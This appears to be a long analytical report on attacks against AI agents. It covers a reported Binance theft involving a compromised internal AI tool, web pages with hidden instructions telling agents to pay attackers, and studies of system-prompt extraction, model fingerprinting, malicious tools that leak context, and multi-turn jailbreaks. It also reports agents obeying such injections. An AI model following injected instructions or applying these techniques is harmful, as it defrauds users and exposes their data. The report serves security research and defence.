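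The opposing view is that users need to know what an assistant can do, and that its security shouldn't depend on their ignorance. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of risks for language model applications, advises developers in the 2025 edition not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If a leaked prompt causes harm, the developer's mistake was putting something in it that didn't belong there, such as a password or a rule about who may see which records. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules anyway by using the application and watching what it refuses.

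In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain safe even if the enemy captures the whole system apart from the key, which is short, random and easy to replace. A system prompt is harder to keep secret than a key because it influences every reply the model gives, so each conversation offers a little evidence about its contents. Instructing the model not to disclose its prompt is also weak protection, as Unit 42 found with Amazon's supervisor agent.

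Some developers publish their system prompts. Anthropic has published those for its Claude apps since 2024. xAI began publishing those for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt made Grok bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. Publication lets outsiders notice such changes. But these prompts are for general-purpose chatbots and mostly concern tone and behaviour, so publishing them doesn't imply that an airline should publish the exact form of a payment record that its booking agent will accept.

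Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes a mechanism that stays secure after it is published, such as a good cipher. A language model that has to decide whether a message is an instruction or data is not that strong, as David C's comparison with SQL injection made clear. Where a decision rests on the model's judgement alone, secrecy might slow an attacker down. Suppose that a fraudulent request works only if it imitates the right one of 20 equally plausible record formats. An attacker who knows the format needs one try, while one who has to guess needs 10.5 on average, and a monitor can alert on the failures. Secrecy stops helping against all attackers as soon as one of them posts the format online.

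The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Akamai itself says, in its follow-up post about the fictional travel agent Varda, that the model should never be the final authority for critical business decisions. They still disagree about how much to disclose where no independent check exists, as with a refund for a fault that nobody can verify.

Even there, a company can separate what customers need from what only its developers use. A customer should be able to find out that an assistant can change a booking, can't give medical advice and reads their order history. Hardly any customer needs the names of a tool's input fields or the raw output of the payment system, which Varda's attacker obtained just by asking. Withholding these details won't stop a determined attacker, but it is worth doing even if it isn't the main defence.

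A developer who instructs an assistant to deny that it has tools or access to customer records is telling it to mislead customers as well as attackers. Customers have good reason to ask where a medical detail or card number might go before they type it into a chat window. In Akamai's survey, no assistant admitted to holding confidential data, and at least a few of those denials were probably false.

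## Real attacks on AI tools and the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They had been preparing since June, and nine days before the theft they used one of Binance's AI tools to get into two engineers' computers. The theft could be a real example of an attacker studying an AI agent and then exploiting it. The evidence so far shows that the thieves did a lot of research on Binance's engineers, but it shows very little about what they did with the AI tool.

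Binance described the attack in a preliminary report posted on X on 3 November. Muncaster (2026) quotes the report at length in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and other journalists add some details.

### From a job interview to the signing service

According to *How Did Binance Get Hacked?* (Kanchwala, 2026), in June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets wanted to install an AI coding tool. The engineer clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

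In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a real job-hunting site, where the engineer's profile mentioned Binance. Two interviews followed. The first was a video call in which a supposed HR representative built trust by sharing a social media account full of personal photos and videos. The second was in a chat app, with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist. Near the end, the engineer was told to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software missed. The malware replaced part of a development tool, connected to the attackers' server and erased evidence of its activity.

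On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to get into the computers of two wallet engineers, one of whom was the engineer from June. There they found a token, a credential that let its holder deploy programs on Binance's servers. On 29 October, they logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen token to deploy their own program, and reached the service that signs Binance's transactions. A cryptocurrency transfer needs a valid signature, so anyone who controls such a service can move the money.

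The attackers took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the transfers went on for almost four hours. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) explains that the attackers had used the signing service to authorise outside programs to move funds, bypassing the normal withdrawal system. While the theft was under way, Binance had to develop a procedure for revoking those authorisations. By 3 November about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted.

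The FBI blames the theft on a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) quotes Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, calling the accusation a "grave political provocation".

### What the attackers learned about people

The theft was an attack chain because the attackers needed the second engineer's computer to reach the wallet engineers, and one wallet engineer's token to reach the signing service. It also included reconnaissance, since the fake recruiter chose someone whose profile mentioned Binance and offered them the new job they wanted.

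It is less clear how much the discovery in June contributed. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, writes that it gave the hackers the opening they needed. ("Vibe coding" means letting an AI model write most of one's software.) But the recruiter could have found the second engineer from a public profile, without the information from June. That information would have been more useful in October, when the attackers were choosing whose computers to attack, though even then they might have found the names in a staff directory. The advertisement may not have been aimed at Binance, because anyone searching for Homebrew could have clicked on it.

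In June, Binance followed the kill chain model by catching an intrusion early and removing it. Changing the credentials made any stolen ones useless, but the attackers still knew who worked on the company's wallets. Hutchins and colleagues expected defenders to learn from each failed attempt, but attackers can learn from them too.

Attackers can also keep trying. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026, some of which also involved fake interviews. Even if each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 58 got through would be about 69%. So one successful interview doesn't show that Binance's defences against such approaches were unusually bad. The permission on the token is harder to excuse. If deploying a program near the signing service had required a second person's approval from a separate device, the attackers would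 have faced an obstacle that didn't depend on how convincing their recruiter was or how much they knew about the staff.

### What happened to the AI tool

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. Muncaster writes that the attackers accessed the tool through the second engineer's computer and used it to compromise the other two machines. A Yonhap news agency report in The Korea Herald calls the tool a springboard, and Landymore says it was hijacked. None of these accounts mentions a prompt or explains what the tool was for, whether it was an agent, or how using it gave the attackers control of two other people's computers.

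The simplest explanation is that the attackers used stolen access. They controlled an engineer's computer and could presumably open whatever that engineer could. If the tool was allowed to run commands on colleagues' machines, asking it to do so may have been enough. If so, a filter for prompt injection would have been little use, because the requests would have come from a trusted employee's account. Binance says it has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits this explanation. In the 2025 theft from the trading agent AiXBT, the thief similarly got into the dashboard that controlled the agent.

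"Compromised" could also mean that the attackers manipulated the tool with injected instructions, or altered its software so that it delivered malware to its users. Rebuilding the tool would make sense in all three cases. Stolen access seems the most likely, but mainly because it requires the fewest assumptions.

It is also unclear whether the attackers gathered information through the tool. Radar Digital writes that the attackers discovered the token while reaching the two engineers' systems, which could mean that the AI tool found it for them. Muncaster writes more specifically that they found it after compromising the first wallet engineer's computer. In that case, the tool may only have given them access to the machine, and they could have searched it by other means. Kanchwala, citing *Fortune*, mentions the token in the account of the June infection. If the attackers had already learned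 in June that this engineer held such a token, they had a good reason to target the engineer again in October.

The attackers must have known by 20 October that the tool existed and had some idea of what it could reach. They got into the second engineer's computer in September, so they had between three and seven weeks to find out. They might have read internal documentation, watched the engineer use the tool or asked it what it could do. Asking it would be reconnaissance on an AI tool as this report uses the term. This is plausible, but nothing published so far supports it over the alternatives.

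### Was the tool the only novelty?

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new element in the theft. In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal said the novelty was "not that the attacker had AI. It is that the victim did." The rest of the attack relied on a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, none of which required a model. Segal calls the theft the first large incident in which the public record even raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

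Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in fake interviews. But Segal mainly advises companies to have engineers run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer they can delete afterwards). This doesn't require Cybore's product, and it would protect them even if they noticed nothing odd about the recruiter.

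Binance's description of the attack conflicts with Segal's. It called the social engineering "more advanced and deceptive" than what it had seen before, and said that its security software couldn't detect the malware. But Binance had just lost $6.3 billion, which gave it an obvious reason to emphasise the attackers' skill. Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX said that experts and officials had warned about fake job interviews for years, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The authorisations that kept money flowing after Binance suspended withdrawals are a better counterexample to Segal's description, because they clearly made the theft harder to stop and Segal doesn't list them.

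Others suspect that the attackers used AI too. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, summarises a Bloomberg report in which security experts say that North Korean hackers may be using models to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. Despite the headline, Constantin writes that nobody has confirmed this, and the article appeared the day before Binance's report. Landymore speculates that the recruiter's photos and videos were AI-made. Segal could accept all of this, since a model may make a step easier even if the step doesn't require one. Using AI this way would also differ from reconnaissance on an AI agent, because the hackers would still be researching people.

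### Web pages written for any agent that passes

There is firmer evidence of criminals using prompt injection, but on a much smaller scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found and described in July. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages, and hid instructions in parts of the pages that people don't see.

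The first page posed as documentation for a Python software library. It told any AI agent working on a coding task that it had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. The site also tried to cheat human developers. The second page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one and rank it first.

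Zscaler tested both pages on its own agent, using 26 different models. Four of the models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model was fooled when it had the real site for comparison. Because the result is a count of models, it doesn't measure how often each attempt succeeds or how many agents outside the laboratory have paid. Zscaler sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting threats, but it also reported that 22 models refused to pay.

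The attackers did not tailor either page to a known target. They relied on assumptions about a type of agent, for example that a coding agent looks up documentation when it hits an error and that some agents can spend money. They could make these assumptions without questioning anybody's agent, and each page would work equally well, or badly, on any agent that visited it.

This makes economic sense. Suppose a generic injection succeeds with probability $p$, a tailored one succeeds with probability $q$, and a success is worth $V$. Research on a single target is worth its cost $c$ only if

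$$(q-p)V > c.$$

Research that raised the probability of getting a $3 payment from 4 in 26 to certainty would be worth only about $2.54 per agent, too little to justify an afternoon studying one company's agent. Binance was worth months of work, and the attackers spent much of their effort on people who could give them access to the signing service. An agent that could approve large payments on its own would also be worth studying. Research that applies to every copy of a widely used product would be easier to justify too, because the attacker can use it against many victims.

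In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. A tool that produces the same hidden text for every buyer would lead to more pages like the ones Zscaler found, while one that adapts the text to a chosen company would make $c$ smaller and tailoring more attractive. The fact that these tools are in development isn't evidence that anyone has used them on a known target.

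### Which attacks become public

Public cases are a poor sample of real attacks, and the bias probably hides reconnaissance on agents more than it hides most other things.

Companies can conceal some losses more easily than others. Large transfers of cryptocurrency appear on public ledgers, and Binance could hardly have kept quiet about $6.3 billion. A company whose support agent gave a stranger a few customer records might never notice, or might settle the matter privately. Binance's report is also uneven. It describes the successful attack in detail but gives little more than a total and some general categories for the 57 threats Binance says it stopped. Details of the failed attempts would be especially useful, because they might show attackers probing a tool and giving up.

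Victims may also not know what happened. The malware on the second engineer's computer deleted the traces of its activity, so Binance may be unable to reconstruct the weeks before 20 October. Segal adds that an employee who suspects a coding test was malicious can't report it without admitting to having used a company laptop to interview for another job. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance, but expects disclosure to be "late and incomplete" at any company that hasn't promised in advance not to punish employees who come forward.

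What the public learns about an attack also depends on what the victim chooses to publish. Binance released its first account quickly, within five days, and was frank about the fake interview but much vaguer about the AI tool. It may not have finished investigating, or it may not have wanted to help other attackers. It may also have been protecting itself, since a detailed account might reveal that the tool had far more access than it should have. Tyler Reguly of Fortra, another security company, told Muncaster that companies need adequate controls on what employees can download and run on a work laptop. A similar question applies to what an internal AI tool can do for whoever is using that laptop.

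Press coverage has tended to overstate the AI tool's role. Landymore's headline attributes the theft to vibe coding, although Binance had dealt with the June infection and the attackers got back in through a job interview. Constantin (2026) writes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the hackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets, but later in the article reports that the tool helped them reach two engineers' systems and that they took control of the wallets nine days later with stolen credentials.

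Security companies that search public web pages will find mostly untailored injections, even if tailored ones are common. Zscaler could find the two campaigns because the attackers had to put their pages on the open web to reach any agent that might visit. An attacker who had studied one company's agent would more likely send it a single email or support ticket, which no outside researcher would see.

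For these reasons, the cases here are weak evidence that criminals don't study agents. The Binance theft involved reconnaissance on people and an organisation, and the two campaigns Zscaler reported used injections aimed at agents in general. No attacker in these cases is known to have questioned a particular agent and used the answers against it. The closest real observation comes from Wiz's decoys, where attackers checked whether an agent would run a command before sending it more.

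The Binance investigation might yet provide a better one. The company has hired independent experts to review its findings. If the AI tool kept logs for September and October, the experts could establish what the attackers asked it, what it returned and whether they used any of the answers on 20 October.

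## Experiments on what the attacker knows about the target

Researching a single target is worthwhile only if it raises an attack's chance of success enough to justify the effort. Victims' accounts can't show how large that increase is, because there is no record of how the same attack would have gone if the attacker had known less. In a laboratory, researchers can measure the increase by giving one attacker a fact about the target, withholding it from another, keeping everything else the same and comparing success rates. Few experiments do exactly this, and most of the facts they have tested so far seem to help the attacker little.

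### Levels of access and knowledge

Security researchers sort attackers by how much of a system they can see. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, like a customer of the booking agent. A white-box attacker has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can use them to calculate gradients, which indicate how changing a word in the input would change the probability of a given response. A grey-box attacker has some access in between, such as knowing the system prompt and tool schemas without having the weights. *MUZZLE* (2026), a system that automatically tests web agents, has a reconnaissance phase that records the agent's prompts, tool calls and outputs during an ordinary task, then picks promising places for an injection. This is grey-box access, because an outsider could make such recordings only on a copy of the agent.

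The three labels combine different kinds of knowledge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) separates access to the model from knowledge of the particular victim. An attacker might have an open model's weights but not know what the victim will ask it to do. In the paper's experiments, even the black-box attacker knows the agent's tool schemas and prompt templates, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. This assumption is sensible for testing an agent's robustness, but it gives every attacker most of what reconnaissance on an agent would discover.

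### Naming the user and the model

The best-known comparison is in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents in simulated office work, team chat, banking and travel. Each of its 629 test cases pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The main attack was an injected message, supposedly from the user to the model, that named both and asked for the attacker's task to be done first. To measure how much the names contributed, the researchers changed only the names in the message. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded.

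A year later, *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with AgentDojo's banking agent, also on GPT-4o. It studied injections that make an agent leak personal data it has seen during its task. The attack success rates below are per attempt.

| Names in the injected message | AgentDojo, 2024 | Banking agent, 2025 |
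|---|---|---|
| None ("the user", "the model") | 45.8% | 12.69% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |
| Right user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Right model | 44.8% | 14.25% |
| Both right | 47.7% | 16.79% |

In AgentDojo, getting both names right added 1.9 percentage points, or about 12 of the 629 cases. A single wrong name cost more than 22 points, or about 140 cases. An attacker can always leave the names out, so using them makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain of them. If the attacker is right with probability $\pi$, naming names pays when

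$$1.9\,\pi > 22.6\,(1-\pi),$$

which requires $\pi$ to be above 92%. (This takes the loss from a wrong user's name as the loss from any mistake. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't test two wrong names together.)

The value of reconnaissance therefore depends on what the attacker would have done without it. An attacker who knows both names does 24.5 points better than one who guesses the user's name wrongly, but only 1.9 points better than one who leaves the names out, a difference small enough to be chance. The second comparison is fairer, because a sensible attacker who doesn't know the names won't make them up. These results also suggest that feeding attackers false names might reduce their success more than hiding the true ones. Lockheed Martin's table of defences includes a column for deception, but neither study tested it.

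The banking results suggest the opposite. A wrong name lowered attack success by 1.59 points and two correct names raised it by 4.1, so by the same calculation a guess helps on average if it is right more than 28% of the time. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the possible gain from correct names as substantial. But their main experiment has 64 combinations of task and injection. If the comparison used the same 64, each is worth about 1.6 points, and every difference amounts to only one to three cases.

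It is unclear why the large penalty for wrong names nearly vanished. The banking attack already failed so often that its success rate had less room to fall, but wrong names also removed a smaller share of its successes, an eighth compared with half in AgentDojo. The injections had different goals, and OpenAI may have changed the model between experiments. These results don't support treating the 22-point penalty as a general rule.

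Phrasing mattered more than names in AgentDojo. Choosing the best of four phrasings for each task raised success by another 10% over the best single phrasing. An attacker can learn which phrasing works best for a task only by trying them on the agent or a good copy of it.

### Knowing what the user will ask

Hofer and colleagues tested whether it helps an attacker to know exactly what the victim asked the agent to do. They used 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. In their black-box method, one model writes candidate injections, another scores the target's responses, and the first revises the most promising candidates. One version of the attacker knew the user's request and the data the agent would see. The other developed a general injection on 18 pairs from three of AgentDojo's four settings, without knowing which task the victim would choose.

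With GPT-5 writing the injections, knowledge of the target made almost no difference to the success rate per attempt. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the informed attacker succeeded 44.6% of the time and the uninformed one 45.2%. Against GPT-5, the figures were 4.5% and 4.7%. Counted per target, the general injections did better against GPT-5, succeeding at least once in four runs on 30% of the combinations, compared with about 14% for the tailored ones.

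The comparison isn't quite equal, because the general search took about four times as long and its training set included some of the test tasks. The general injections also never worked on GPT-5 in the travel setting, which Hofer and colleagues had left out of the training set. An attacker facing a robust model may therefore still need to know what kind of work the agent does, even if not the exact request.

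When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote the injections instead, knowing the task raised success from 10.7% to 36.6% against Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 2.8% against GPT-5. The more capable attacker had not needed this information. If this pattern holds more widely, this kind of reconnaissance will become less useful as the models that write attacks improve.

Hofer and colleagues partly explain why general injections work. When an agent reads an injection, its input already contains the tool schemas and much of the user's data, so the attacker can state a goal and leave the agent to fill in the details. This explanation applies less to attacks that have to imitate something specific, such as the payment record in Akamai's fictional example about Varda.

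Other studies also suggest that many injections work without a good guess about the user's request. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), a study of AI coding editors, tried five instructions from the developer and found that they made little difference to the attack. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026), by contrast, describes an attack on chatbots in which the attacker must predict the user's request or its purpose. Its experiment pairs each malicious page with the request the attacker expects, so it measures the attack's success when the prediction is right but not when it is wrong. Some requests, such as summarising a web page, are easy to predict.

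Knowing the user's field may help an attacker a little. Jia, Wang and colleagues trained their malicious-tool attack, described below, on simulated users from ten fields such as travel and medicine. Agents chose the malicious tool for 86% of new users from the same fields and 76% of users from other fields in the same dataset.

### Knowing the model

White-box access did not help the attacker much in these experiments. Hofer and colleagues' gradient-based attack succeeded on 23–24% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, about half the rate of the black-box method. That comparison also reflects a difference in method, since the black-box attacker used GPT-5 to write fluent text. A better test replaced the gradients with random choices and left the rest of the white-box attack unchanged. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%, so the gradients added nothing.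 Both versions still tested their candidates on the model, which an attacker without a copy of it couldn't do as freely.

The effect of knowing an agent's defences is harder to isolate. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports attacks on a Llama3-8B agent in 16 AgentDojo cases, before and after optimising the injected text. Optimisation raised the number of successful attacks from 0 to 5 against a detector, from 1 to 7 against a defence based on instructions to the model, and from 1 to 9 with no defence. Since the largest gain came without a defence, these figures mostly reflect the benefit of optimising the text for the model.

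Such optimised text works poorly on other models, which is the best evidence that knowing which model an agent uses helps an attacker. Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The task-specific injections succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 24.7% on a larger model from the same family, and less than 2% on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test somewhat exaggerates the drop because it included only injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B. Even so, text optimised for the wrong model family would almost always fail.

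These injections consist largely of text that looks like gibberish and is tuned to one model. Attacks in ordinary language can transfer to other models much better, as the malicious tools described below did, so an attacker using them would gain less from identifying the model.

### Identifying a model from its answers

An attacker can't reliably identify a model by asking it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that most of the models they tested couldn't correctly name themselves, and several gave another model's name. Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4. An attacker who believed this and addressed the agent as GPT-4 would make the kind of mistake that halved the attack success rate in AgentDojo.

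LLMmap identifies a model from its responses to eight questions, including some about the model's origins, some on controversial subjects and some that are deliberately malformed. Software turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network matches the results to a known model. The researchers trained and tested the network on simulated applications with varied system prompts, degrees of randomness and retrieval methods, using different settings for testing than for training.

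The tool distinguished between 42 versions with 95.3% accuracy, or about 90% with only three questions. When the researchers left a model out of the network's training and only added a sample of its behaviour to a database, accuracy averaged 81%. Models that companies have adapted to their own needs may be harder to identify. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap for the different task of matching derived models to their parents, and its first choice was right in 5 of 22 cases.

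Monitoring for such questions probably won't stop a careful attacker. Blocking or altering the answers to two types of question cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but switching to other questions restored much of it. LLMmap also reached about 90% accuracy with thirty everyday requests chosen at random from a public collection, which would look like ordinary chatbot use in a log.

Pasquini and colleagues also attacked a target they had identified. They ran their own copy of HuggingChat, an open-source chat application with web search, using a version of Phi-3-mini as its model. After LLMmap identified the model, they tuned an injection on another copy of it and put the injection on a simulated web page. When the application read the page, it recommended a fictitious cryptocurrency. This is a complete chain from reconnaissance to exploitation, but only one success. They didn't test an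 untailored injection for comparison, and instead referred readers to earlier work.

### Extracting system prompts

System prompts seem easy to obtain. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) takes its title from the result of a capture-the-flag study, a contest in which the attacker tries to obtain hidden information. It also cites a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions) were vulnerable to system prompt extraction.

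These percentages depend on what counts as extraction. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts exact copies, near copies and text with the same meaning. A paraphrase may be enough to learn a refund rule, but an attacker who wants a password or the name of a tool needs the exact text. According to the paper, successful extraction also doesn't show that an attacker can achieve other objectives, such as overriding the application's instructions.

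A leaked system prompt may contain nothing useful to an attacker if, for example, it only tells a chatbot to be cheerful and answer in French. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* says a prompt's value to an attacker comes from the privileged information it contains. None of the experiments above compares attackers who were given the system prompt with attackers who weren't, so they can't measure that value.

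### Malicious tools that collect an agent's context

Attackers can also gather information through a tool the victim installs. A tool normally receives only the inputs the agent passes to it. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write names and descriptions for a malicious tool so that agents would choose it and pass it the user's prompt, the conversation so far or the list of installed tools. The training rewarded descriptions that led an agent to choose the tool and reveal more. The attacker knew which kind of agent the victim used, but not the underlying model, the user's request or the other tools.

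These are the results for the version that collected tool lists. The last column is the product of the other two and estimates how much of the list the attacker gets from an average user.

| Model running the agent | Chose the malicious tool | Share of the tool list revealed when chosen | Share revealed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B (used in training) | 86% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 87% | 49% |
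| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 92% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85% | 84% | 71% |

The version that collected the user's prompt did even better on Qwen-3-8B. The agent chose it for 92% of users and then passed on the prompt almost word for word. A test on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was closer to real use. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools to choose from, and it picked the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases. When it did, the text it passed on closely matched the original in meaning.

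All these figures assume that the user has already installed the tool, so an attacker's overall success rate would be lower. They are a good measure of how much an installed tool can learn. Jia and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use the stolen context to tailor further attacks or to find valuable tools to exploit, but they don't test either. Even without a further attack, the theft does harm if the conversation contains medical or financial details. It is unclear whether a list of tools would help with a second attack, especially if the attacker already has a malicious tool in place.

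### Multi-stage prompt inference

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) comes closer to the full sequence, at least in theory. It considers an attacker who extracts a confidential document or code from a company's assistant through a series of harmless-looking questions, and it divides the attack into reconnaissance, exploitation and exfiltration.

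Their mathematics concerns how many questions the attacker needs. Let $S$ be the secret and $O_t$ the assistant's answer at turn $t$. If no answer adds more than $\ell$ bits to what the earlier ones revealed about the secret, then the information $I$ that all $T$ answers reveal is limited to

$$I(S;\,O_1,\dots,O_T)\le \underbrace{\ell+\cdots+\ell}_{T\text{ answers}}=T\ell.$$

The attacker therefore needs at least $H(S)/\ell$ questions, where $H(S)$ is the initial uncertainty in bits. A random nine-digit code has about 30 bits of uncertainty, so finding it with certainty from yes-or-no answers takes about 30 questions. The same bound applies to questioning a person or searching a database, and it doesn't establish that an assistant will answer the questions.

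In one simulation by Balashov and colleagues, the attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns. This result is hard to give much weight because the paper doesn't name the target model and lacks the evaluation section and appendices that its text refers to. Its detection rates are also inconsistent. The introduction gives 96% with a 5% false alarm rate, but the results table gives 75% at the same false alarm rate for what appears to be the same detector.

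The study assumes the reconnaissance step and illustrates it with an invented conversation. In it, an attacker who already knows that the code has nine digits gets the assistant to confirm this, then suggests one code and learns that it is wrong. By the study's own measure, the first answer provides no information, and the second provides about 0.0000000014 bits because it rules out one of a billion possible codes. Nearly all of the 30 bits come from the later questions about individual digits.

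The attacker has also learned that the assistant is willing to discuss the code, which could be the most useful discovery. But the formula counts only information about the secret, so it leaves out what the attacker learns about the assistant's behavior. Measuring the value of that knowledge would require running the later questions with and without the opening ones, and the researchers report no such comparison.

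### From stolen information to a successful attack

Studies of extraction mostly stop once the attacker has the information, while studies of exploitation mostly start by giving it to the attacker for free. In principle one could combine them. Suppose reconnaissance gives the right answer with probability $e$ and a wrong answer that the attacker believes with probability $w$. If right information raises the success rate by $g$ and wrong information lowers it by $l$, the net gain is

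$$eg - wl.$$

By AgentDojo's figures, an attacker who was right about the names 95% of the time would gain $0.95\times1.9-0.05\times22.6$, or about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for an attacker who was always right. A few mistakes would thus remove most of an already small benefit.

Such calculations are only rough, because the information one study extracts may not help the attack in another. LLMmap identifies models with 95.3% accuracy, but in AgentDojo, attacks that addressed the model by its correct name did slightly worse than attacks that used no name. Identifying the model would help only if the attack depended on it, as with gibberish text optimised against a particular model.

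Attackers may gain more by watching how the target responds to the attack itself. *SkillJect* (2026), which tests malicious instructions hidden in add-ons for agents, reports that success on one model fell from 97.2% to 80.5% when the attacker couldn't use feedback to revise them. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded on 0.5–4% of tasks across seven agents, while injections that the attacker could revise over as many as 64 attempts succeeded on 31–95%. In both experiments, attackers with feedback also had more attempts, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the feedback.

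A direct test of reconnaissance would need three groups of attackers with the same attack method and number of attempts. The first would question the agent before attacking it, the second would receive another agent's answers presented as the target's, and the third would receive nothing. Comparing the first and third groups would measure the value of reconnaissance, including the effect of any mistakes. The second group's results would show whether false information reduces attack success as much as the wrong names did in AgentDojo.

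## Experiments comparing single-turn and multi-turn attacks

Researchers have rarely measured the value of reconnaissance directly. They have much more often compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and some of these comparisons show very large gaps. Many researchers conclude that single-turn evaluations miss attack chains, which is true of some chains, but part of the gap arises because attackers with more turns get more tries.

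An attacker with several turns can also adapt to the model's replies and build on what earlier turns revealed or changed. These advantages are hard to separate, and most studies vary all of them at once.

### Large gaps on chatbots

In 2024, developers tested their defences mostly with single-turn attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated attacks with expert red-teamers, who could converse with a model as they would on ChatGPT, against the same four defences. According to a summary in *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025), three automated single-turn attacks never got past a defence called CYGNET, while the human jailbreaks succeeded on 70.4% of harmful requests. Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, with 2,912 messages in total, or about five each.

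The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it established that a 0% success rate for automated attacks can be badly misleading. It didn't isolate the effect of multiple turns, because the experts could also think about each refusal, change strategy and try again, which the automated attacks could do much less well or not at all.

A year later, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley et al., 2025), from the networking and security company Cisco, reported a similar gap for eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers tried 1,024 single-message attacks on each model, and 13.11% succeeded on average. They also ran conversations, typically five to ten turns long, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo adapted each message to the target's last reply. These succeeded 64.21% of the time on average, and 92.78% of the time against Mistral Large-2.

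Cisco drew its single-turn prompts at random from its own database, but its multi-turn tests used 96 chosen goals, with five strategies for each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model at the time, judged whether the multi-turn attacks had succeeded. Cisco sells the product it used to run the tests, and the paper recommends security products of that kind.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) repeated the comparison on 15 closed models and found less uniform results. The attack success rate rose from 18.10% for single messages to 73.35% for multi-turn attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4. It fell on Amazon's three Nova models, for example from about 34% to 7.89% on Nova 2 Lite.

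The two tests must contain substantially different attacks, because adding turns could hardly have lowered the success rate by 26 points if the multi-turn attacks had been the single-turn ones plus some extra chances. The gap between the tests therefore can't be attributed to the number of turns alone. Conley and Chang conclude that the tests measure overlapping but distinct properties, which seems right. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so their figures don't apply directly to agents.

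### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

Agents, unlike chatbots, let attackers spread an attack over a series of tool calls. Each call can change a file, an account or a database, and the next call starts from the changed state. *STAC* describes attacks of two to six tool calls in which only the last call is harmful. In one example, an agent compresses an important document to save space and deletes the original as a duplicate. It then deletes all compressed files, including the only remaining copy.

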